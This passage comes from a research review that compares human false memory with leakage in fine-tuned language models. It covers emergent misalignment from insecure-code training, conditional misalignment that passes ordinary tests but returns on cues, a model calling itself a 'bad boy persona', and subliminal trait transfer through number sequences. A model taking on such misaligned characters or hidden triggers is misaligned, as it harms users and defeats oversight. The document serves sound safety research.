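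| Can leakage fall while the trained material stays? | Yes, especially with practice on closely linked material | Every remedy removes as much of the trained material as of the leakage | Yes, if the remedy changes what the examples imply |
| Does checking an answer help? | Yes, if the model still has the knowledge to spot the error | No improvement on errors the model can identify when asked | Not much, because the same rule or character guides the check |
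| Does the stated purpose of the examples matter? | Only as far as it changes their associations | Different leakage from purposes with equal associations | Yes, because it changes what the examples imply |

### Strength, variety and direction

False recall and the penguin experiment both suggest that leakage should be greatest where the links are strongest, but it is not obvious which links matter in a language model. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained each model on harmful answers from one combination and tested it on all twelve. Harmful behaviour spread more strongly to the same task in a different subject than to a different task in the same subject. Human association norms, which largely reflect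 word meaning, might have suggested the opposite, so researchers should measure association in the model itself.

Askin and colleagues also found that some prompts leave more room for harmful answers than others. A model can easily give bad advice about a risky investment, but it can hardly summarise a passage of mathematics harmfully without writing nonsense. If weakly linked prompts also leave less room for harm, leakage will seem to depend on association when it really depends on that room. Even a test using prompts that leave equal room may not rule out inference, because according to *The persona selection model*, a trained model can keep several possible characters, and the prompt can make one of them more likely. The inference account would be harder to defend if leakage varied with association among prompts where the inferred character would behave equally badly.

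In the DRM task, false recall rises with each extra associate, so the effects of training examples from several topics should add up if each topic is linked to the same untrained behaviour. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, proposes a harder test that spreads a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects. If leakage is only a by-product of changes to shared weights, this should dilute it. The inference account predicts more leakage, because someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money and sport is more likely to be malicious than someone who is only wrong about medicine. Nadaf found that leakage increased with four subjects, by more than combining the weight changes from separate training runs could explain. That favours the inference account, although the result comes from a single model with 14 billion parameters.

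Tests of this kind need a suitable scale. Suppose a model gives hostile answers 1% of the time, and each of two training sets multiplies the odds of a hostile answer by five. Either set alone raises the rate to 4.8%, but together they raise it to 20.2%. In percentage points, the combined increase is much larger than the sum of the separate increases, even though each set adds the same amount to the log-odds. Researchers can avoid being misled by this if they compare log-probabilities or log-odds, and Nadaf mainly uses log-probabilities.

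The direction of association is more useful for choosing between theories of association than for testing them against inference. If leakage works like spreading activation, only links from the training data to the untrained behaviour should matter, but if it works like global matching, links in both directions should. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so experiments that use only this measure cannot distinguish between the two theories. The inference account can also predict a difference between directions, because archaic bird names are strong evidence of a 19th-century author, but much 19th-century writing doesn't mention birds.

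### Reducing leakage

People who remember a list well tend to make fewer false recalls, so accurate and false memory don't have to increase together. The sparrowhawk experiment suggests how developers might separate the two in a model. McClelland and colleagues found that the network did not need to practise everything it had already learned. In each round they showed it the sparrowhawk and the two other birds once, the two fish 0.2 times each on average, and the plants not at all, for a total of 3.4 presentations instead of nine. The results were nearly the same. When they spread the same amount of practice evenly over all the old items, the network took longer to learn the sparrowhawk fully. If leakage in language models works the same way, practice on closely linked material should be the most efficient protection.

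By contrast, when Askin and colleagues tried to repair models that were already misaligned, good examples from almost any subject and task brought harmful answers close to zero, whether or not the examples matched the original training. This is easier to explain if the model has a general character that any good example can correct. But repairing a model after the damage differs from protecting it during training, and these models had learned to be safe across many subjects beforehand.

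*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that broad misalignment appeared late, after models had nearly mastered the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. The sparrowhawk network also learned the easy part first and did its damage while learning the rest. This resemblance suggests that the two effects may have a similar cause, but misalignment might also appear late because a model needs many examples before it settles on a new character.

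A remedy can also hide leakage instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* examines three remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and rewording the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour. Each can leave a model that seems fine on ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains cues from the bad training data. Either account can explain this, since a cue could reactivate an association or lead the model to adopt a character again.

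Checking an answer before giving it would be the model's version of source monitoring. The model has no memory of the training session, but it may still retain the fact that sand is usually beige. On the associative account, asking the model to check should therefore help it correct an answer such as vermilion sand. On the inference account, a malicious character has no reason to correct a harmful answer, and a 19th-century character would see nothing wrong with out-of-date facts. OpenAI reports that misaligned reasoning models occasionally describe themselves in their reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". A separate reader could use such remarks to catch the problem even if the model's own check failed.

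### The purpose of the examples

When Betley's group presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The inference account predicts this, because a helpful teacher might write such code. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the longer post, compares the two kinds of training to a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

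The associative account can also explain this result. Words about a course link the code with teaching and defence, and give the model a cue to tie the bad code to. A later prompt about dinner lacks that cue. The result therefore does not decide between the accounts, and it may not hold for every model. In Nadaf's experiments, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers only about 7% more strongly than the first step on the educational version. After training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%. These rates are so low that the comparison is a weak test of either account.

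A better test would change what the examples imply while keeping their associations almost the same. One set of prompts could say that the user wants insecure code and another that the user does not, with identical code as the answer to both. Researchers would first have to check that the original model's internal activations were close for the two sets, since the word "not" may change them a lot. If they were close, the associative account would predict similar leakage from both sets, while the inference account would predict much more from the set where the user did not want insecure code.

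## The mathematics of how training on one example changes other answers

Whichever account of leakage is right, fine-tuning can change a model's answers only by changing its weights, so part of the problem is mathematical. For example, if one training step makes "vermilion" more likely in a sentence about joy, we can calculate how much more likely it becomes in a sentence about sand.

### A model with two weights

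A model with only two weights is enough to show how the calculation works. It takes an input of two numbers, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results:

output = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

Suppose both weights start at 0, so every output is 0, and the correct output for the training input (1, 0) is 1. To correct the error, the training algorithm uses the gradient, which lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. In this model the gradient equals the input, because increasing w1 changes the output by x1 times the increase, and likewise for w2 and x2.

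One training step adds the learning rate times the error times the gradient to the weights. With a learning rate of 1 and an error of 1, the weights become (1, 0). The output for (1, 0) is now 1, as intended, but the output for (0.6, 0.8) has also risen from 0 to 0.6, although that input was not in the training data. The output for (0, 1) is still 0.

These changes follow a simple rule:

change in output = learning rate × error × (trained input · other input)

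The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products, as in the formula for cosine similarity. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) give 0.6, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0. The last factor in the formula is the gradient overlap, which is how much the weight change needed for one example also changes the output for another.

### The one-step formula

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the full derivation in three steps.

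Call the training prompt u, the word that follows it in the training text y, and some other prompt o. First, if the weights change only slightly, the log-probability of a word after prompt o changes by roughly its gradient times the change in the weights. Second, a training step changes the weights by minus the learning rate, η, times the gradient of the loss on the training example. Third, the weights affect probabilities only through the scores that the model gives to each word, so each gradient splits into two parts: how the scores depend on the weights, and how the log-probability or the loss depends on the scores. Putting the parts together gives:

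Δ log p(o) ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u, y)

The left side is a list with one entry per word in the vocabulary. The formula omits terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate.

G is the error term: the model's probabilities after the training prompt minus the ideal ones, which are 1 for the word in the training text and 0 for all others. Training on a word that already has a high probability changes little because G is small, while a surprising word such as "vermilion" gives a large G.

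K is the gradient overlap, also called the empirical neural tangent kernel. It is a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. Each entry is the dot product of the gradient of one word's score after prompt o and the gradient of another word's score after prompt u. If the two prompts rely on different weights, the entries are close to zero and the training step hardly changes the scores after prompt o.

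A is the softmax term. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the scores matter. A therefore subtracts the average change from each score's change, with the average weighted towards words that are already likely after prompt o.

Suppose a model knows only three colour words, and the training text pairs joy with vermilion. To keep the sum short, suppose also that each word's score overlaps only with the score of the same word in the other sentence, and that the learning rate times this overlap is 0.5. (All the numbers are invented.)

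| | Yellow | Beige | Vermilion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the joy sentence | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Push from the training step (−G) | −0.90 | −0.09 | +0.99 |
| Change in score in the sand sentence | −0.45 | −0.045 | +0.495 |
| Probability in the sand sentence before the step | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Change in log-probability in the sand sentence | −0.33 | +0.08 | +0.62 |

The weighted average of the score changes is −0.12, and subtracting it from each change gives the last row. An increase of 0.62 in log-probability multiplies a probability by about 1.85, so one step raises the probability of vermilion as a colour for sand from 1% to nearly 2%. With a tenth of the overlap, it would reach only about 1.06%.

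Ren shows the same effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. After one large step of training on a picture of a 4, the network gave a higher probability to the label "4" both for that picture and for a picture of a 9, which looks rather like a 4. Its answer for a picture of a 0 hardly changed. The trained answer carried over to a similar picture, just as vermilion carried over to sand, but the network did not get better at recognising 9s.

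A language model's answer has many words, and each depends on the words before it, so the full calculation adds up the effect of every trained word on every word of the other answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, avoids most of this calculation by applying the formula only to the first word of an answer. It cites evidence that the first word largely determines whether a model will refuse.

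### Overlap in real models

For a vocabulary of 100,000 words, K has 10 billion entries, so researchers usually estimate its overall size. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* for models that read both images and text. They trained the models to solve nine-piece jigsaw puzzles, where the answer is a list of nine numbers. A model with 3 billion weights then scored 6.1 instead of 88.8 on a test of locating objects in pictures. The trained models often gave a bare list of numbers when the test required labelled coordinates, so the format of the puzzle answers had leaked into the other task.

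When the training answers included reasoning written by GPT-4o, the estimated overlap with the old task was smaller and the score fell only to 74.2. Reasoning written by a puzzle-trained version of the model did less damage, leaving the score at 84.6, even though its overlap was generally larger than that of GPT-4o's reasoning. The size of K therefore isn't enough to predict the harm, because a large overlap can either raise or lower the probability of a good answer.

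Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, show what decides between the two. For the weights in a model's final layer, the effect of training on one word on the log-probability of another is:

η × (g(o) · g(u)) × (h(o) · h(u))

Here h(o) and h(u) are the final internal activations for the two prompts, and g(o) and g(u) list how each word's score would have to change to make the chosen word more likely. Activations for different texts usually point in broadly similar directions, so h(o)·h(u) is usually positive and the sign of the effect depends on g(o)·g(u). Training on "vermilion" in one sentence makes "vermilion" more likely in the other, and tends to make competing words less likely. The earlier layers add a similar but more diffuse effect, which can also link different words. On this analysis, the distance between the two prompts' internal activations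 captures part of gradient overlap but leaves out whether the prompts call for the same words.

Ren and colleagues trained models on school maths problems whose solutions start with phrases like "To solve this". The models gradually became less likely to answer multiple-choice questions with a plain A, B, C or D. Each example did little harm, but the harm added up because all of them pushed in the same direction. When the maths solutions used a different format from the one the models had learned for multiple-choice questions, the models still learned the maths but largely kept their old behaviour, as the associative account predicts. The inference account could also explain this result, but only with the extra assumption that the models learned a rule tied to the format.

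The formula covers only one step, and fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. Ren assumes that if prompts are ranked by how much an example affects them, the ranking stays fairly stable during training, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the estimated overlap settled within a few dozen steps. But *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that in a small model, one example's influence on another can suddenly peak or change sign as the network moves from one stage of learning to the next. Overlap measured before training is therefore a better guide to the first steps than to the finished model.

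The formula is also compatible with both accounts of leakage. If training on insecure code gives a model a malicious character, it does so through steps like these, and the gradients for code and for questions about dinner must overlap somewhere. The associative account adds something to the formula only if gradient overlap is large between texts that the model also links by some other measure, such as one text making the other's words more likely.

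### Features that share space

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a link for insecure code. The paper starts from the common view that a model's internal activations are a sum of feature directions, each standing for a concept or trait. A layer with 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. Models seem to represent many more features than that, so some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. In small test networks, features that often occur together come to point in similar directions.

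The derivation is short. Write the activations h as a sum of directions d, each multiplied by the strength f of its feature:

h ≈ f(1) × d(1) + f(2) × d(2) + …

Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code shifts the activations by an amount α along the direction for insecure code. The strength of any other feature j, which researchers measure as the dot product of its direction with the activations, then changes by:

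Δf(j) ≈ α × (d(j) · d(insecure))

If the direction for insecure code is (1, 0) and the direction for toxic language is (0.6, 0.8), a shift of 1 along the first raises the component along the second by 0.6, the dot product of the two directions. Because both directions have length 1, this is also their cosine similarity. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-weight model, with directions in place of inputs.

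The derivation starts from a shift in the activations and doesn't explain why training on code produces that shift when the prompt is about something else. That depends on the weights, and therefore on K. Minegishi and colleagues partly fill this gap by measuring the shift during training. As they trained the smallest of their models, its activations on general questions moved towards both the insecure-code and the toxic features, and the number of misaligned answers rose.

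They tested five models. They found feature directions with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 100 features that best distinguished insecure from secure code, the 100 that best indicated secure code, and the 100 that best distinguished toxic from harmless text. They then fine-tuned each model on either insecure or secure code and asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o judged the answers. Before fine-tuning, none of the models gave a misaligned answer.

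| Model | Similarity of secure code to toxic features | Similarity of insecure code to toxic features | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

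In every model, insecure code was closer to the toxic features than secure code was, and training on it produced more misaligned answers. Among the three Gemma models, misalignment also rose with similarity, but this relationship did not hold across families. Llama had the highest similarity but gave fewer misaligned answers than gpt-oss, whose similarity was much lower. Gemma-2 2B gave more misaligned answers after training on secure code, at a similarity of 0.047, than Llama did after insecure code, at 0.303. Comparing families may not be fair, because the autoencoders came from different developers and differed in size. However, three models from one family are not much evidence for a proportional relationship. The order of the Gemma models also depends on the data, since Gemma-2 9B gave more misaligned answers than the 2B model after training on bad health, career or legal advice.

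The toxic features are also an imperfect proxy for misalignment. They mostly promote swear words and insults, but some of the misaligned answers were polite, including one that proposed abolishing taxes and starting a cult.

Minegishi and colleagues then used the similarities to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples closest to the toxic features, and trained Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell by 34.5%, from 87 to 57. Removing a random half reduced them only to 84. In the 9B model, the filter cut them from 62 to 27, while random removal cut them to 53. On the 2B model, a filter that used a language model to judge how dangerous each piece of code looked did almost as well, leaving 59 misaligned answers.

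Some of the benefit may come from removing more of the insecure code, which should help whichever explanation is right. Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational, since they didn't move the features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changed. The results also fit the inference account. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that insecure code lies near toxic language because the two occur together in online forums, but a model might also place them close together because both indicate a careless or hostile author.

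### A lower limit on spillover

The feature derivation gives a rough size for one unwanted change. Awasthi and colleagues prove that under certain conditions some change is unavoidable. With their scaling factor set to 1, the theorem is:

spillover ≥ c × (γ × r / σ)²

Spillover is again half the average squared change in the outputs on other prompts. Here r is the size of the model's error on the fine-tuning examples before training, and c is a positive constant. A weight change of length 1 can move the outputs on those examples by at most σ. If that weight change is a combination of the fine-tuning examples' gradients, it moves the outputs on the other prompts by a root-mean-square amount of at least γ, the overlap.

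The proof follows from these definitions. To correct an error of size r, the weights must move at least about r/σ. Gradient descent moves them almost entirely along the gradients of the training examples. If moving in any such direction changes the other outputs by at least γ per unit of distance, the correction must change those outputs too. In the two-weight model, training on (1, 0) gives r = 1 and σ = 1. If all the other prompts are (0.6, 0.8), γ is 0.6 and the spillover is half of 0.36, or 0.18. If they are all (0, 1), γ is 0 and the theorem does not rule out an edit with no side effects.

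The theorem assumes that training uses gradient descent on squared error, whereas language models use the logarithmic loss. It also assumes that the examples are few compared with the weights and that none of their gradients is a combination of the others. The gradients must change smoothly near the starting weights, and the initial error must be small enough that the weights stay close to their starting values. The guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, because γ reflects the direction with the least overlap and more examples bring more directions. It therefore applies better to a few corrections than to a fine-tuning set of several thousand examples.

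Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small models with artificial data, including one with a single attention layer. They trained each model on two populations of inputs, A and B, then changed the correct outputs for 32 examples from A and fine-tuned on those. In the attention model, spillover onto B was 0.006 when the two populations varied along entirely different directions and 0.149 when they varied along the same directions. A penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values reduced the movement, but substantial spillover remained where the overlap was large.

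In another experiment, distance between inputs did not predict spillover. Both populations had the same centre, but the inputs in B were increasingly spread out, which put them further from the fine-tuning examples on average. Spillover onto B increased. This rules out the idea that nearby inputs change most, at least for ordinary distance. The result is less of a problem for cosine distance, which ignores the length of a vector. In the two-weight model, doubling (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 1.6) moves it further from (1, 0) and doubles the change in its output, but its cosine with (1, 0) is still 0.6.

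Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap of this kind could explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names took on a 19th-century persona in answers unrelated to birds. They have not tested this in a language model.

### Overlap without shared meaning

Two prompts can overlap in a model's weights even when people see no connection between their meanings. The clearest case is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. In a prompt, researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue number sequences such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

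Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and some smaller open models. It usually requires the teacher and the student to share a base model, which is hard to explain if the numbers contain a hidden message about cats that any model could read.

The two-weight model shows how a shared base could matter. The input (1, 0) stands for a request for numbers, and (0.6, 0.8) stands for a question about animals. Training a teacher on the animal question moves its weights from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which raises its output by 1 for that question and by 0.6 for the number request. A student with the same original weights is then trained to match the teacher on the number request only. This moves the student's weights to (0.6, 0) and raises its output for the animal question by 0.36, so it picks up part of the teacher's preference without being trained on that question.

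The transferred amount is the overlap squared, 0.6 × 0.6, because the preference has to pass from animals to numbers in the teacher and back again in the student. In a real network, the gradients depend on the weights. A student with a different base may have no such overlap between the two prompts, or an unrelated one, and then the second half of the journey fails. (The calculation simplifies the cat experiment, in which the teacher's preference came from a prompt and not from a change in its weights.)

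The training method may also matter. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If the paper's title is right that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, then the overlap that carries the preference depends on which weights training can change as well as on what the base model has learned.

Minegishi and colleagues explain a similar experiment with owls differently, suggesting that the numbers may lie close to owl-related features in the model's activations. That would make subliminal learning a kind of association, but one that no list of human word associations would predict. Under either explanation, leakage between texts that people see as unrelated is not in itself evidence that a model has inferred a general rule.

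### Does the direction matter?

Gradient overlap, unlike spreading activation, is the same in both directions. Zhang and colleagues prove that if one training step on text u raises the log-probability of text v, then a step on v from the same starting weights raises the log-probability of u by the same amount, apart from terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate. Apart from those terms, both changes equal the learning rate times the dot product of the two texts' gradients, which is the same in either order.

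Human false recall depends on direction, since backward association strength predicts it far better than forward strength does. A single training step is more like global matching in this respect, because both are symmetrical.

The symmetry holds only if both steps are plain gradient descent on the log-probability with the same learning rate. Many developers instead use Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients, so two examples can lead to differently scaled steps. The symmetry also applies only to log-probabilities, because changes in percentages depend on how likely each word was beforehand.

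Leakage can also be much stronger in one direction than the other when training continues until the model has learned each example. In the two-weight model, take the inputs (1, 0) and (1.2, 1.6), and train on one of them until its output has risen by 1. Training on (1, 0) moves the weights to (1, 0) and raises the other output by 1.2. Training on (1.2, 1.6) moves the weights only to (0.3, 0.4), because the longer input needs a smaller weight change, and raises the output for (1, 0) by just 0.3. The leakage is four times as large in the first case, although the gradient overlap is 1.2 in both. Stronger leakage in one direction therefore does not necessarily mean that a fine-tuned model is behaving like a network of spreading activation. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare single steps of the same size, or correct for how far the weights had to move to learn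 each example.

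## Tests of false recall and word association in models that are not retrained

On the associative account, leakage follows links that a model had before fine-tuning. Researchers can look for these links by giving an unaltered model the tests that psychologists give people. The study material goes into the prompt, so the model's weights don't change.

### Word lists in the prompt

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six open models 12 DRM lists in one message, then tested them on 168 words, one per message. The models answered with one letter to mean that a word was on the lists and another to mean that it was not. The researchers varied the wording and layout of the prompts in 30 ways, because small changes like these can alter a model's score. They did not let the models write out their reasoning, since people in these experiments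 have little time to reflect. People who study the same lists falsely recognise about 70% of the lures.

| Model | Unrelated words called old | Lures called old |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

All six models recognised at least 98% of the listed words. The three larger models made almost no errors on lures. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes mistook related lures for listed words, as people do, but much less often. Qwen2 7B made many errors on lures, but it was wrong about unrelated words just as often, so association does not explain its errors.

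In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1 eight lists totalling 120 words. It recognised every studied word, even after solving maths problems. It also wrongly recognised 11.4% of lures, compared with 5.3% of other unstudied words. Cao and colleagues count this as a human-like false memory, but the 6-point gap is small, and eight lists have only eight lures. Two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected every lure.

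*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found more errors in a much larger comparison of 54 open models, which ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. On average, the models accepted 45.1% of lures, compared with 76.5% for people. But they accepted many unrelated words too. Their acceptance rate was only 16 percentage points higher for lures than for unrelated words, compared with a difference of 46 points in people. Most of the models' errors therefore came from a general tendency to answer yes. The average also counts every model equally, including very small ones that may barely manage the task, which helps to explain why it is so much worse than the results for the larger models that de Langis and colleagues tested.

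### Exact words and general meaning

Most language models have an advantage over people in this task, because a mechanism called attention gives them access to every earlier word in the prompt. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove this advantage, using two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. These models carry information forward in two stores. The attention store keeps a separate entry for every token. The other, the recurrent state, is a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads.

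Afendulev and colleagues had the models read a list, erased one of the stores, and then asked whether the exact word "sleep" was on it. Both models correctly answered no with only the attention store, but often answered yes with only the recurrent state. In the latter case, they rarely accepted words unrelated to the list, but tended to accept "sunlight" after reading a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". They did not tend to accept it when only one part of the word had appeared.

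With only the recurrent state, the models never retrieved a value from a short dictionary, but they kept 70–80% of their accuracy in following an instruction to answer in a particular language. With only the attention store, they could name the language but answered in it about 1% of the time.

This division resembles the one in fuzzy-trace theory between verbatim memory and gist, although the "sunlight" error fits global matching better because it depends on shared parts. Erasing a store also puts a model in a condition that did not occur in training, which may cause errors. Afendulev and colleagues addressed this by combining the attention store from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the fact from the first text in the language requested in the second. They tested facts and languages this way, but not lures.

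A model scores almost perfectly when the word list is in its prompt, but fine-tuning leaves no record of the training words for it to consult. The score may therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles material it has learned through training.

### The fan effect

People also confuse facts that share a part. Suppose they learn that the lawyer is in the church, that the lawyer is in the park and that the sailor is in the bank. They will recognise the facts about the lawyer more slowly, and sometimes less accurately, than the one about the sailor. Psychologists call this the fan effect. The lawyer has a fan of 2 because two of the facts involve him.

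Spreading activation offers an explanation: the lawyer has a limited amount of activation to pass on, and each extra fact takes a share. In ACT-R, a theory of memory associated with John Anderson, who first described the effect, the strength of the link from a cue to a fact is:

strength = S − ln(fan)

S is the maximum strength. A fan of 2 lowers the strength by 0.69, and a fan of 20 lowers it by 3.0. People should therefore have weaker evidence for a true fact when its parts also appear in many other facts.

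Cao and colleagues put 32 pairs of people and places in the prompt and found that GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 99.1% at a fan of 1 to 91.5% at a fan of 2. They then ran a larger test with made-up names for objects and places, so that the model could not rely on existing associations. Each of five runs had 980 studied pairs, with fans from 1 to 20. Half of the 1,960 test questions were about studied pairs, and the other half combined objects and places that the model had seen, but not together.

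The model correctly recognised 97.0% of studied pairs at a fan of 1 and 98.8% at a fan of 20, but its false alarm rate for recombined pairs rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. Cao and colleagues also measured the model's log-odds of "old" over "new". For recombined pairs, the average rose from −4.7 to about 0, where the two answers are equally likely. For studied pairs, it rose from 6.6 to 8.3, whereas spreading activation predicts a fall.

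Global matching predicts this pattern, as Hintzman's cubing rule shows. If a stored pair that shares one half with the test pair has a similarity of 0.5, it adds 0.125 to the test pair's familiarity. At a fan of 1, a recombined pair half-matches two stored pairs and scores 0.25, while a studied pair matches itself and scores 1. At a fan of 20, the recombined pair half-matches 40 stored pairs and scores 5, while the studied pair matches itself, half-matches 38 others and scores 5.75. The studied pair still leads by 0.75, but the recombined pair now scores much higher than a studied pair did at a fan of 1. A model that applies the same standard to every pair will therefore start to accept recombined pairs.

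False alarms also rose with fan in both human experiments that Cao and colleagues use for comparison. In one, they rose from 9% to 22%, while correct recognition did not fall consistently. In the other, correct recognition fell from 98% to 90%. GPT-4.1 also made more false alarms as the conversation grew longer, from 12.7% among the earliest questions to 64.9% among the last, even though the exact facts were in its prompt.

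### False recall in embedding models

A text-embedding model turns a piece of text into a single vector, which search programs use to find passages with similar meanings. It cannot reread a list. *The Geometry of Forgetting* used one to encode the words and lures of 24 DRM lists, and counted a test word as recognised if its cosine similarity to the stored words reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.82, which excluded every unrelated word, 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%) passed, close to the human rate of about 55%.

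The match is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the choice of threshold. Studied words scored 1.000, presumably because each matched its own stored copy. The lures "sleep", "needle", "rough" and "sweet" scored between 0.819 and 0.835, and the unrelated words for those lists averaged about 0.67 to 0.70. A threshold of 0.81 would accept all four lures, while 0.84 would reject all four and still accept every studied word. Both are about as reasonable as 0.82, which the paper describes as a convention.

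Lures scored higher than unrelated words across a wide range of thresholds, so the associations are clearly present in the vectors. A harder test would be whether the scores predict which lists cause false recall in people, who falsely recall "sweet" about half the time but hardly ever "bitter".

A second paper from the same research group, *The Price of Meaning* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), compared each test word with the average of a list's vectors. The embedding model from the first paper again accepted 58.3% of lures, this time at a threshold of 0.864. Another embedding model, with a threshold of 0.82, accepted only 5 of the 24 lures (20.8%), so the human-like rate is not a general property of embedding models.

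Ray Barman and colleagues also prove that some memory systems cannot avoid these errors by changing the threshold. Suppose three studied words score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and a lure's vector is exactly the average of theirs. If the score is a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, the lure must score 0.88, so any threshold that accepts all three studied words also accepts the lure. A lure slightly off the average will still pass if the studied words score far enough above the threshold, and Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures met this condition.

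The proof assumes that the system scores every test word with the same weights, so it does not apply to a system that compares each word with a stored copy of that word. This is why a threshold of 0.84 could work in the first experiment. Ray Barman and colleagues accept that a system could avoid the proof's conclusion by keeping an exact record of the list.

Ray Barman and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, a list of words in its prompt and asked whether the lure, a related word that wasn't on the list, had been on it. The model made no errors on any of the 24 lists in five runs. They credit explicit reasoning, and suggest that people can't reject the lure in the same way because people check a memory using the same memory system that produced the error. But they asked the model only for a yes or no, so it may have looked the word up through attention.

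### Semantic leakage

Association influences a model's answers much more on open-ended prompts, which often have no right answer, than on recognition tests, where the model can find the right answer in its prompt. Gonen and colleagues, who first described semantic leakage, wrote 109 prompts that each contained an irrelevant word or phrase, and paired each with a control prompt that left it out. One pair was "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" and "His favorite food is". The Leak-Rate is the percentage of pairs in which the answer to the prompt with the irrelevant words was closer in meaning to those words than the control answer was, with ties counting as half. A model unaffected by the irrelevant words would score about 50%.

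All 13 models had Leak-Rates above 50% on each of three automatic measures of similarity. GPT-4o scored between 70.4% and 85.0%, depending on the measure. These rates can overstate how often the irrelevant word affected an answer, because half of the unaffected pairs would still count as leakage by chance. A Leak-Rate of 77%, for example, could come from real leakage in 54% of pairs. As a check on the automatic measures, two people who did not know the study's purpose judged Llama 3 70B's answers, and their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%.

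Leakage also came from unintended meanings of words in the prompt. When a prompt described a woman who "got cold feet" before speaking and stayed at home the next day because of an injury, GPT-4o named her ankle as the injured part. Asked for a recipe to make in a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than the base models. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training rewards specific answers over generic ones, and an irrelevant word in the prompt is an easy source of specific detail.

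Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four versions of Qwen2.5 to see whether smaller models leak less, and added 720 prompts about colours. On one measure, the Leak-Rate for the colour prompts was 60.7% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 71.8% for 1.5 billion, 77.4% for 3 billion and 73.4% for 7 billion. The 3-billion model scored high largely because of repetition, as when it put tangerine orange candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing. Low leakage can mean that a model makes little use of context. The smallest model often scored low because it made no use of the first sentence. For example, it wrote that the woman in the next sentence saw a tree, whether the house was charcoal black or emerald green.

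### Leakage between different people

Semantic leakage could still be a crude kind of inference, in which a model might take a man's love of koalas as a clue to his character and then guess what else such a man would like. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by linking the koalas to a different person from the one the model was asked about. They used 246 irrelevant concepts and wrote each prompt in three ways. In two, both sentences were about the same person, identified by a pronoun or a name. In the third, the sentences were about different people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is".

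All nine models still leaked when the names differed, and four leaked more than they did when the names matched. The models cannot have relied only on a profile of Michael, because the prompt contains no information about him.

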